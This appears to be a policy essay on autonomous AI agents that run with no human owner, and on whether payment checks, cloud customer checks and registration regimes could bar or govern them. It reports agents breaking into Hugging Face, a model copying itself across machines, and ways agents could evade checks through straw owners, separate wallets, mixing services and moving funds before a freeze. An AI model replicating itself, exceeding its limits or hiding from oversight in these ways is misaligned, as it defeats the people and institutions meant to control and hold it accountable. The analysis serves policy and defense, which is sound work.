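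Ball considers the eventual number of ownerless agents deeply uncertain, from comparatively few to unimaginably many. There is good reason to expect few for now, because an agent would have to find clients, control its own money and pay for its failures, and it could not take with it the models that succeed most often. But these obstacles look temporary, given how fast the freelance scores have risen.

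Even a small number of ownerless agents could do serious harm. Qu and colleagues compare them with early computer viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

Owner checks can also work by raising an agent's costs, without blocking every sale. Suppose most cloud providers refuse the agent in the $600 example, and the few that don't check for an owner charge twice as much. Its weekly costs rise to $1,060, so it needs six jobs a week at $200 each instead of three. If it finds only four, it will run out of money even though some providers are still willing to rent it a machine.

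## Owner checks on payments and rented computing

An agent that buys computing power needs a payment service and a hosting provider, so at least two businesses can ask who owns it. Many of these businesses already check their customers, and some must do so by law. Refusing agents that have no owner binding should therefore work at least as well here as anywhere else. But these businesses identify the account holder, who may not be the one using the account.

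### What a customer check covers

FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) sets out what American law requires when somebody opens a bank account. FinCEN is the part of the US Treasury that fights financial crime. In outline, the bank does four things:

1. It collects the customer's name, address and other identifying details.
2. It verifies the customer's identity as far as is reasonable and practicable, for instance by looking at a passport.
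3. It checks the name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists.
4. It keeps a record of the information it used.

None of these steps shows whether a person or a program will operate the account. The translator probably passed this check years before she had an agent. After her death, the agent could log in with her password, and the bank would mistake it for the customer it had already verified.

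The bank may still stop her agent by accident. Her family doesn't know about the agent, but they will almost certainly tell the bank that she has died. The bank will then freeze her account, and the card that pays for the server will stop working, perhaps long before it expires.

A cryptocurrency exchange typically asks a new customer for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie, and it can monitor the customer's deposits and withdrawals. But once the customer moves coins to a private wallet, the exchange can't control who spends them. Marino and Juels explain that checks on cryptocurrency work mainly at "on- and off-ramps", the places where people exchange it for ordinary money, goods or other cryptocurrency. An agent that both earns and spends stablecoins may never need an exchange.

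Cloud providers usually check less. Many ask only for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. If the card works, a bank has probably identified the cardholder, but the cloud provider doesn't see the bank's records. A provider that accepts cryptocurrency may not have even this indirect assurance.

### American rules on stablecoins

American banks must have a formal programme for identifying customers. Money transmitters, which include cryptocurrency exchanges, face looser rules. According to FinCEN, they need procedures for verifying customers, and they must collect identifying information for transfers above $3,000. The agent in the earlier example, which rented an H100 for about $460 a week, could pay for six weeks at a time and stay below that threshold.

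People who only spend cryptocurrency are not money transmitters. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance in which FinCEN distinguished users from businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency.

The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, will treat stablecoin issuers more like banks. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FinCEN and four other regulators proposed the rules on identifying customers in June 2026. The law firm Troutman expects a final version in 2027, with issuers having another 12 months to comply. FinCEN estimates that about 50 issuers would have to follow the rules at first.

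Even then, the issuer would identify only its direct customers. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the proposal excludes anyone who acquires stablecoins by other means. Suppose a publisher buys $10,000 of stablecoins from the issuer and pays an agent $500 for a translation. The agent then sends $460 to a cloud provider. The issuer has identified the publisher but doesn't know whether the agent has an owner.

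The regulators considered requiring "global" checks on everyone who uses a stablecoin but provisionally rejected them as unfeasible, according to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected that the framework "does not do enough" about crime in these later transactions. FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect more identifying information on cross-border transfers, including cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

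### American rules on rented computing

The United States came closest to a general identity check for cloud customers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal (reproduced in Justia, 2024) carried out an earlier presidential order and covers both opening an account and keeping one.

A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The proposal would therefore have required providers to identify the "beneficial owner" of every account (the person who ultimately owns or controls it), as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The proposal would also have covered companies that resell computing power.

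The proposed rule would have been a useful check on agents, although a person who owned an account could still have let anyone's agent use it. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025, and the department does not appear to have completed it since.

The department has instead concentrated on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

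The rule applies above a total of 12 million points of processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, and an agent renting one H100 would fall far below it. The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a data centre could comply fully and still rent to an ownerless agent.

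The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by letting the Commerce Department restrict remote use of chips and other controlled technology, though mainly by the same countries. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current one in January 2026, and the Senate had not voted on it by late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

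The bill exists because the department has long held that its export powers do not cover cloud services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the policy research group IAPS, traces this view to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The November rule partly works around this limit by placing conditions on the chips that data centres buy. IAPS also finds the Senate text too narrow, because it covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train the same models on a managed service.

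### The European Union and India

The EU has stricter rules for cryptocurrency. Exchanges and similar businesses must identify their customers. Since the end of 2024, they have also had to send the names of the payer and the recipient with every transfer, however small. If a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet they claim to own, the business must verify that they own it. From July 2027, a new regulation will ban these businesses from offering anonymous accounts.

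But these duties fall on businesses, and the EU has not banned private wallets. An agent could receive stablecoins from one private wallet and send them to another without going through a business that has to make these checks. A cloud provider that receives such a payment has no general duty under EU law to verify its customers either. EU law does require domain-name registries to verify registrants' details, which could hinder an agent that needs a website.

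India has the broad cloud rule that the United States abandoned. Since September 2022, a direction from its computer emergency agency has required data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent virtual servers to keep customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers. They must also record why the customer wants the service and who owns the customer's business, and keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Cryptocurrency exchanges came under India's anti-money-laundering law in March 2023.

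The same direction applied to consumer virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, responded by removing their servers from India and serving Indian customers from abroad.

| | Customers of cryptocurrency exchanges | People paid in stablecoins to a private wallet | Customers who rent servers |
|---|---|---|---|
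| United States | The exchange needs procedures to verify them | No check by the issuer | No general duty to verify them |
| European Union | The exchange must verify them | No check if the payer also uses a private wallet | No general duty to verify them |
| India | The exchange must verify them | No check if the payer also uses a private wallet | The provider must keep validated details |

An Indian cloud provider would have validated records on the translator, but the rule doesn't require it to check which agent runs on her server or whether she is still alive.

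### What agent payments record about the buyer

Payment schemes for agents could fill part of this gap because they are designed to distinguish an agent from its user. They differ greatly in what they record.

In AP2, the scheme from the walking boots example, the signed mandates and receipts show that the holder of some key approved the purchase. How sure a shop can be that this was a real person depends on who issued the user's credential, or on how carefully the agent's provider checks its users. If the shop accepted any key, an agent could create two keys and sign as both the user and itself.

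Visa's scheme identifies the agent to the shop, and the payment uses an ordinary card. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a substitute card number linked to the customer's own card. In both cases, a bank has identified the cardholder at some point.

A typical stablecoin payment through x402, which lets websites charge agents directly, contains the payer's wallet address, the recipient's address, the amount, the period in which the payment is valid, a number that prevents reuse, and a signature. None of these identifies a person. The company that processes the payment may compare the wallet with lists of suspicious addresses, but a new wallet would not be on them.

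| Scheme | Who has checked a person? | Can a purchase go through when no owner is left? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The issuer of the user's credential or the agent's provider, if anyone | Until the approval expires, or with a fraudulent approval |
| Visa and Mastercard | The bank that issued the card | Until the bank or the scheme blocks the card |
| x402 | Nobody, unless the seller asks separately | Yes, as long as the wallet has money |

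These schemes serve somewhat different customers. A shop selling boots will probably want cards, refunds and a delivery address, while a company selling data or computing power by the second may prefer x402, which can handle tiny payments without an account. x402 requires the least information about the buyer, and it suits the purchases an ownerless agent most needs to make.

### Would stricter checks push agents towards cryptocurrency?

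Hadfield and colleagues consider stricter identification for agents that open bank accounts or rent AI chips, limits on the kinds of payment agents can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They worry that an agent could accumulate money faster than regulators could respond.

They warn that tight limits could drive agents to less regulated systems, and their main concern is cryptocurrency. They consider it particularly dangerous because it has no built-in identity checks and its payments are irreversible. Extending customer checks across the economy might close that route, but they expect this to be burdensome and hard to do evenly. They suggest that AI companies start by training their models to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it.

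That training could stop a commercial assistant from turning to cryptocurrency on its own. It would do much less to stop a released agent, because the maker can give the agent explicit permission before releasing it. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also retrain it.

Decades of money-laundering controls offer some evidence about how large the shift might be. The simplest measure is the share of criminal money that authorities catch, and that share is small. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities had frozen about 2.2% of criminal proceeds in the preceding years and confiscated about 1.1%. Ronald Pol, who studies financial crime, argued in 2020 that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover.

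Such figures probably understate what the checks achieve, because they include only seized money. When a bank refuses to open an account for a fraudster, it may prevent a fraud without confiscating anything. Nobody can directly observe how much crime would happen without the checks.

A study of Colombia by David Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams found clearer evidence that the checks change where money goes. After stricter bank controls began in 2008, deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the rules kept some drug money out of banks. The study does not show that the drug trade shrank. The affected banks also cut lending elsewhere, and small firms that depended on them lost sales and jobs.

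Cryptocurrency makes it easier to avoid the controls. In a 2021 study of Bitcoin transactions, Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar concluded that exchanges that check their customers could hardly keep out tainted money, even if they dealt only with one another, unless governments severely restricted who could transact with whom. Stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, but Marino and Juels point out that launderers still use stablecoins widely.

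Agents are more constrained than criminals in some ways and less in others. A drug dealer who cannot use a bank can hold cash or buy a restaurant, while an agent would need human help to do either. But a dealer usually wants to spend the profits in the ordinary economy, which eventually means passing through an off-ramp. An agent mainly needs servers and access to a model, and it can already buy both with cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues are therefore probably right that strict checks would move some agents elsewhere, especially those whose clients will pay in cryptocurrency.

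### Can anyone close the rental market?

If payments are hard to control, cloud providers might be a better place to check. Supporters of this idea point out that AI chips are expensive physical objects, and that a few companies make or own most of the powerful ones. Stopping an agent from stealing cryptocurrency may be difficult, but a cloud provider can switch off the machines it rents out. A larger operation also needs more machines, which makes it easier to notice.

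The sceptics reply that an enormous number of chips are already in data centres, offices and gaming computers, and nobody keeps a list of them. Some hosts rent out powerful machines and ask hardly any questions. If those hosts started checking, an agent could pay people to buy chips in shops, or rent machines through a fake AI start-up. Countries with looser rules would attract business from stricter ones, as the VPN companies' departure from India suggests.

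Much of the disagreement is about scale. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's trial, has about 27 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Closing the rental market would not stop an agent that had such a card in someone's home.

A much larger model would be easier to keep out. A 10-terabyte model would fill the memory of 125 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, and might need 160 to leave room to run. At $2.74 an hour each, 160 H100s would cost about $74,000 a week. Few small hosts could supply that many, and a large one would probably want to know who was paying. But 160 is far fewer than the 760 or so H100s at which the November rule applies.

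Buyers whom the American government wanted to keep away from advanced chips have been able to rent access to them. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60%. A rule on selling chips can miss this much computing power. This is not evidence that identity checks fail, because the rentals were generally legal and providers had no general duty to prevent them.

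Strict rules would shut ownerless agents out of most of the supply of computing. The sceptics are probably right that no government can keep every unidentified buyer out, and the task gets harder as small models improve. But an agent confined to gaming cards and careless hosts would be in a much weaker position than one that could rent from anybody.

### What partial checks achieve

The recent restrictions on Chinese companies give some idea of what happens when checks cover only part of the market. These companies have owners, lawyers and a lot of money, so they can probably cope with restrictions better than an ownerless agent could.

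Buyers who have to get around the rules pay higher prices. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) links a chip markup of $2.8 million to buyers' willingness to take the risk. That markup is on chips rather than rentals, but a host that pays more for its chips, or risks losing its supply, would presumably charge more too. A higher price can keep an agent near its break-even point from renting as effectively as a refusal would.

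The choice of hosts also narrows. Nvidia first told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that by late November some sellers of Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply specialist AI cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The seller of a scarce product can therefore impose checks on companies that no regulator has inspected. Nvidia could in principle also make owner bindings a condition of supply, though it would have little influence over hosts that use second-hand chips.

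Checks also leave records. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants cloud companies' customer lists before it allocates chips. Investigators can't tell from a list whether a customer is a straw owner, but it gives them a name to start from.

Records from a business that checks identification can help investigators find other businesses an agent has paid. Suppose an agent pays five hosts from the same wallet, and only one asks for identification. If that host discovers that its customer is an agent with no owner, investigators can follow the wallet's payments on the blockchain to the other four. The agent could hide the trail by using separate wallets and mixing services, but these cost money and give it more chances to make a mistake.

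Repeating the checks can also make an agent more likely to be caught. Suppose an agent has to get past an exchange, a host and a model provider every month, and each has a 10% chance of catching it. Its chance of getting through one month is 0.9³, or about 73%, and its chance of getting through six is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. If each check had only a 2% chance of catching it, its chance of getting through six months would be about 70%. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but they may not be, since a straw owner who satisfies one business will probably satisfy the others.

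Even the stricter of these checks would remove copies too slowly to stop an agent that copies itself. Losing 27% of copies a month is about 1% a day, while each copy in the earlier example made a new one every ten days. The checks would also have to either slow the copying by making each new machine more expensive or lead investigators from one captured copy to the rest.

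## Whether to bar ownerless agents or register them

Suppose the dead translator's agent runs on a server she had prepaid for a year, and the cloud provider learns in month four that she has died. The provider could shut the agent down or let it keep running under its own registration. People who write about agents disagree about which rule the law should set, and the choice changes what a missing owner binding means.

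### Exclusion

An exclusion policy requires every agent to have an owner. Businesses refuse to serve an agent without one, and whoever hosts it shuts it down. Hadfield's off-switch would work this way if the registry accepted only agents with owners.

The first argument for barring ownerless agents is that no one is liable for the harm they do. Barring them also loses society little, because owned agents can do the same work. A publisher that loses the translator's agent could hire another one running the same model that afternoon. Shops also wouldn't have to judge an agent's conduct.

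The usual objection to barring ownerless agents is that some people will release them whatever the law says. Qu and colleagues expect liability to have little effect on people who act out of ideology, curiosity or malice, especially when releasing an agent is cheap. But they accept that control by cloud providers and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". A rule that keeps ownerless agents rare could be worth having even if it doesn't eliminate them.

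A sudden shutdown can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the translator's agent has ten half-finished jobs, some paid for in advance, its clients either lose their money or miss their deadlines. Barring the agent would be fairer if an administrator first completed the jobs or refunded the clients.

### Ball's case for registration

Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional makes the main argument against a full ban. He thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that some could do useful, lawful work. Barring them all would cut off the lawful agents' income and give them more reason to turn to crime.

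Ball would therefore let lawful ownerless agents trade under their own identifiers, while businesses blacklisted the criminal ones and froze their assets. He would still keep all ownerless agents away from certain things by default. His example is an agent that buys the houses on his street and bulldozes them. An agent might be able to operate a bulldozer, but only agents connected to a responsible human would have permission to.

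Ball thinks people may one day regard deliberately releasing an agent as a crime. The law could, without contradiction, punish the person who released an agent and still tolerate the agent itself.

Ball's claim that some ownerless agents will inevitably exist is the weakest part of his argument. It shows only that a ban would be incomplete, and every country bans theft even though theft is inevitable too. Ball must also show that a ban would do more harm than good, and for this he relies mainly on a comparison with the War on Drugs, in which prohibition made the drug trade and its effects worse.

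### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug prohibition is hard to enforce partly because buyers want something that no lawful seller offers. An ownerless agent's clients usually want something that owned agents also sell, such as a translation or some code. Under a ban, some clients would still buy from an ownerless agent if it charged less, but they would have much less reason to break the law than a drug user has.

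The sellers also differ, because a person shut out of lawful work still has to eat, whereas an agent that can't pay for computing power stops running. Exclusion could therefore directly reduce the number of ownerless agents. But the survivors would be the ones best at crime or at hiding, and Ball's comparison fits them well.

Whether exclusion increases crime depends on how many lawful agents it drives to crime. Suppose there are 100 ownerless agents, 80 lawful and 20 criminal, and the authorities have identified five of the criminals. Exclusion and registration both shut out those five. Exclusion also shuts out the other 15 criminals. Suppose 10 of them then run out of money. If more than 10 of the 80 lawful agents turn to crime because they can no longer trade, exclusion has increased crime.

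Nobody knows whether the real share would be above or below that one in eight, because it would depend on what the agents were built to do. An agent with firm instructions to obey the law might stop when its money ran out, while one told to survive by any means might keep going. Qu and colleagues think good alignment, meaning training that gives an agent the goals and limits its makers intend, would make agents less likely to turn to crime but wouldn't rule it out.

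### Would the threat of exclusion deter an agent?

Ball's system also relies on agents behaving well to avoid the blacklist. According to Arbel and colleagues, a threat like this should work if the agent has a goal, is competent enough to see that a penalty would set that goal back, and would lose more from the penalty than it gains by breaking the law. The agent does not need feelings or a fear of punishment.

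For an agent that cares only about money, the condition is:

gain from the offence < chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose a fraud would bring in $5,000. If the authorities catch the agent, it loses the $10,000 in its wallet and another $5,000 in future earnings. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $3,000, so the fraud is still profitable. At 40%, the expected loss is $6,000, so the agent should refrain. But if the agent can move its $10,000 out of reach first, it has only $5,000 to lose, and even certain detection would only cancel the gain.

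Copies weaken the threat further. If ten copies pursue the same goal, each with its own wallet and registration, blacklisting one removes about a tenth of their combined earning power. A person sent to prison has no copies to carry on for them. Arbel and colleagues make the related point that penalizing the wrong AI does not deter the one that broke the law.

Ball considers blacklisting either a single running agent, which may be easy to replace, or a whole model family. Under the second option, crimes by some ownerless agents running GPT-5.6 Sol would shut out all the others. He expects AI systems to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and thinks collective punishment would give those systems a reason to align their successors well.

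Collective punishment of a model family is speculative, and Ball presents it partly as a thought experiment. A lawful agent can't stop a stranger running the same model from committing fraud, so the threat gives it little reason to change its own conduct. Criminals could also hurt competitors by committing crimes with the model those competitors use. With an open-weight model, someone could alter the weights slightly and claim that the result belongs to a new family.

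The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a reason not to rely on deterrence, because they knew about a limit and broke it anyway. They faced no explicit penalty, though, so their case doesn't show that penalties fail. The translator's agent commits no crimes, but it may never apply for registration because nobody has told it to.

### The A-corp

Both policies leave open what legal form an agent's business should take. Without legal personhood, an agent can't own the money in its wallet, and a client can't sue it for breach of contract. The AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, which they call an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, would solve both problems. It works as follows:

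1. Identifiable humans own the company, which can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs, for instance to spend up to $500 on advertising.
4. Each of the company's actions must carry the certificate. Without it, the company has legally done nothing.

The certificate leads back to the owners, who are responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The law can also penalise the company through its property. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in control to share access only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. Over time, each company should behave like a single agent with stable aims, so a fine could influence it.

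An A-corp needs human owners, so it doesn't legalise ownerless agents. An agent without an owner would have to find a person willing to own the company, and that person might own it in name only. The proposal is closer to barring ownerless agents than to registering them, as Ball proposes, although it gives owned agents far more independence than they have now.

Hadfield and colleagues see advantages in letting people sue an agent's company, but doubt that legal personhood is necessary. Existing law can already hold owners responsible, and a new kind of company might help people shift liability onto an agent. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) also finds that neither accountability nor moral worth yet justifies making AI systems legal persons.

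### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where about 2.3 million businesses are registered, has drafted a law for a similar company. The General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, within a supervised 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage the company, which would have exactly one "member", roughly its owner. During the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware business or other organisation and could not be another AIC.

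Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to give the member's name and contact details, a registration number and the date its trial ends. A shop would learn who the owner was, which the Chinese system hides from shops. The draft doesn't set out a cryptographic proof for this disclosure, so the shop would have to check the number with the state.

The member would not normally have to pay the company's debts, as long as the company had enough capital. Suppose the state set the minimum at $50,000 and the company owed $30,000. The company would need more than $80,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or near-cash assets. The member would have to make up any shortfall, and creditors could enforce that duty. The member would lose its protection if it used the company for fraud or knowingly let the company operate outside its stated purpose.

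The draft also covers the loss of an owner. If the member dissolves or goes bankrupt, it stops being a member, and an AIC without a member must close. The AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time while somebody sells its assets and pays its debts. A rule like this would have given the translator's clients an orderly end to their translation jobs.

There are two gaps. First, the member could be a company, and the death of the person behind it would not automatically end the AIC. The member must name a living individual as its representative, but that individual need not own anything. Second, closing the AIC legally doesn't switch off any software. Applicants must swear that they can terminate their agent, but that is little help once the applicant has gone.

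In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue, much as Ball does, that prohibition would fail. They warn that the activity would move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Both have a stake in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing it.

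Delaware had only published a draft of the proposal when Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August that the state had introduced it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the state's General Assembly. It would need a three-fifths majority in both houses. In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

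### Argentina's bill

*Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent to the Senate in May 2026. The bill, part of a wider reform of company law, would create a corporate category for businesses run by AI. The draft still required a human in charge, according to *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026), despite headlines about companies without humans. If so, the bill would not legalise ownerless agents.

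The Senate took up the reform in June, but it was still a bill on 27 September. That day, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported criticism from experts who feared that nobody would be held responsible for what these companies did.

Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a sponsor of Idaho's law as saying that personhood could weaken individual accountability and cause confusion in courts and contracts.

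### People the law can find

The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan disputes that companies are a precedent for independent AI agents. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. All have acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". New Zealand's Whanganui River, for example, has human guardians who act on its behalf.

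An ownerless agent reverses this arrangement, because it can act without anyone's help but has no officeholder. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability on three types of case: one firm both builds and deploys the agent, two known firms build and deploy it, or nobody can identify the builder or the deployer. All five fail in the third case because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would give the lawsuit a named defendant, she argues, but would not provide a representative, any assets or a way to make the agent stop.

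Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles, and aims to make a human accountable for each agent again. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a record of the agent's full lifetime, and suspension.

Ball could answer that an agent can reply to a court's questions, and that the law could require it to deposit money and run only on hosts that will switch it off on request. Those requirements would address Rajagopalan's points about assets and stopping the agent fairly well. But there would still be no one to prosecute, and a court would have little reason to trust an agent's testimony about itself. Her argument is therefore strongest against ownerless agents in work where money can't repair the harm.

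### Bonds and frozen wallets

If an agent has no owner to sue, the law can try to make sure that it has money to take. Werbach proposes a registry with three tiers:

| Tier | What registration involves | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier | The legal system can tell that the agent exists |
| Standard | A defined legal status for the agent | Legal protections, including limited liability, as a reason to register |
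| Full | A surety bond and an agreed way to settle disputes | Money for people the agent harms |

A surety bond is a guarantor's promise to pay up to a fixed amount if the registered party fails to meet its obligations. In Werbach's design, a smart contract would hold the bond, and courts could set limited liability aside in cases of abuse.

Werbach wants registration to identify who is responsible, so the registry isn't designed for ownerless agents. A bond might suit them, but a guarantor normally recovers what it pays out from the customer, so it might demand the bond's full amount in advance from an agent it couldn't pursue. A $10,000 bond would then tie up almost 17 weeks of running costs for the agent that spends $600 a week, and would cover only a fifth of the damage from a $50,000 fraud.

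Qu and colleagues suggest focusing on the agent's assets. Courts could freeze its funds, or seize them and transfer them to somebody else, such as its victims. The law could also recognise the agent as a legal person for limited purposes, so that people could sue it or a regulator could fine it. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield the people behind the agent, so they would keep those people partly liable.

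Freezing funds hurts a self-funding agent more than it hurts most human offenders, who can borrow from relatives. Suppose an agent holds $6,000 in a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze and $4,000 in a cryptocurrency that nobody can. Before a freeze, it would have enough to cover its expenses for almost 17 weeks; afterward, it would have enough for less than seven. An agent that expected this would hold less of the stablecoin, and it could move its money within seconds of a warning. A registry could therefore require registered agents to keep their savings where a court can reach them.

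The court would also have to decide who owns the earnings. The translator's clients pay into her bank account, so the money belongs to her estate. Seizing it as an ownerless agent's property could take money from her heirs.

### What registration would change about detection

If the law bars all ownerless agents, a missing owner is enough reason to refuse one. If the law lets some of them trade, a missing owner no longer shows that an agent is breaking the law, though a missing registration may. A registered agent can also commit fraud, so somebody has to judge its conduct too.

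Consider a million agents, 1,000 of them ownerless, with 99.99% of owned agents properly registered. Suppose 900 of the ownerless agents would register if the law allowed it, and 45 of these are offenders. Of the 100 that would not register, 50 are offenders. The table assumes that no ownerless agent has a false owner.

| | Exclusion | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Agents refused | about 1,100 | about 200 |
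| Ownerless offenders among them | 95 | 50 |
| Harmless ownerless agents among them | 905 | 50 |
| Owned agents among them | about 100 | about 100 |
| Ownerless offenders that pass the check | 0 | 45 |

Registration spares 855 harmless agents but lets through 45 offenders, which could be detected only by their behaviour. Exclusion looks better at catching offenders here partly because the example assumes there are no straw owners. An agent that would lose all its business without an owner has a strong reason to pay someone to pose as one. If 450 of the 900 did so, the exclusion check would miss them, and nobody would know they were ownerless.

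Registration's main advantage for detection is that lawful ownerless agents could openly identify themselves, so the authorities could count them, watch how they behave and keep them away from real estate or heavy machinery. If they were barred, they would all have reason to hide.

But a person who wanted to avoid liability could falsely register an agent as ownerless and keep collecting its profits. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who wanted to stay anonymous, might have found this useful. Registries would have to look for hidden owners of agents registered as ownerless, for instance by tracing payments to a person's wallet. Requiring a larger bond for ownerless agents would make false registration more expensive, and keeping the people behind an agent liable would make it riskier.

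Judging agents by their conduct also requires a fair way to correct mistakes. If an owned agent is blacklisted because a competitor falsely reported it for fraud, its owner can complain, produce records and go to court. An ownerless agent on the same blacklist might be able to write an appeal, but it has no legal standing to bring one. Its funds would stay frozen in the meantime, and it might stop running before anybody read the appeal.
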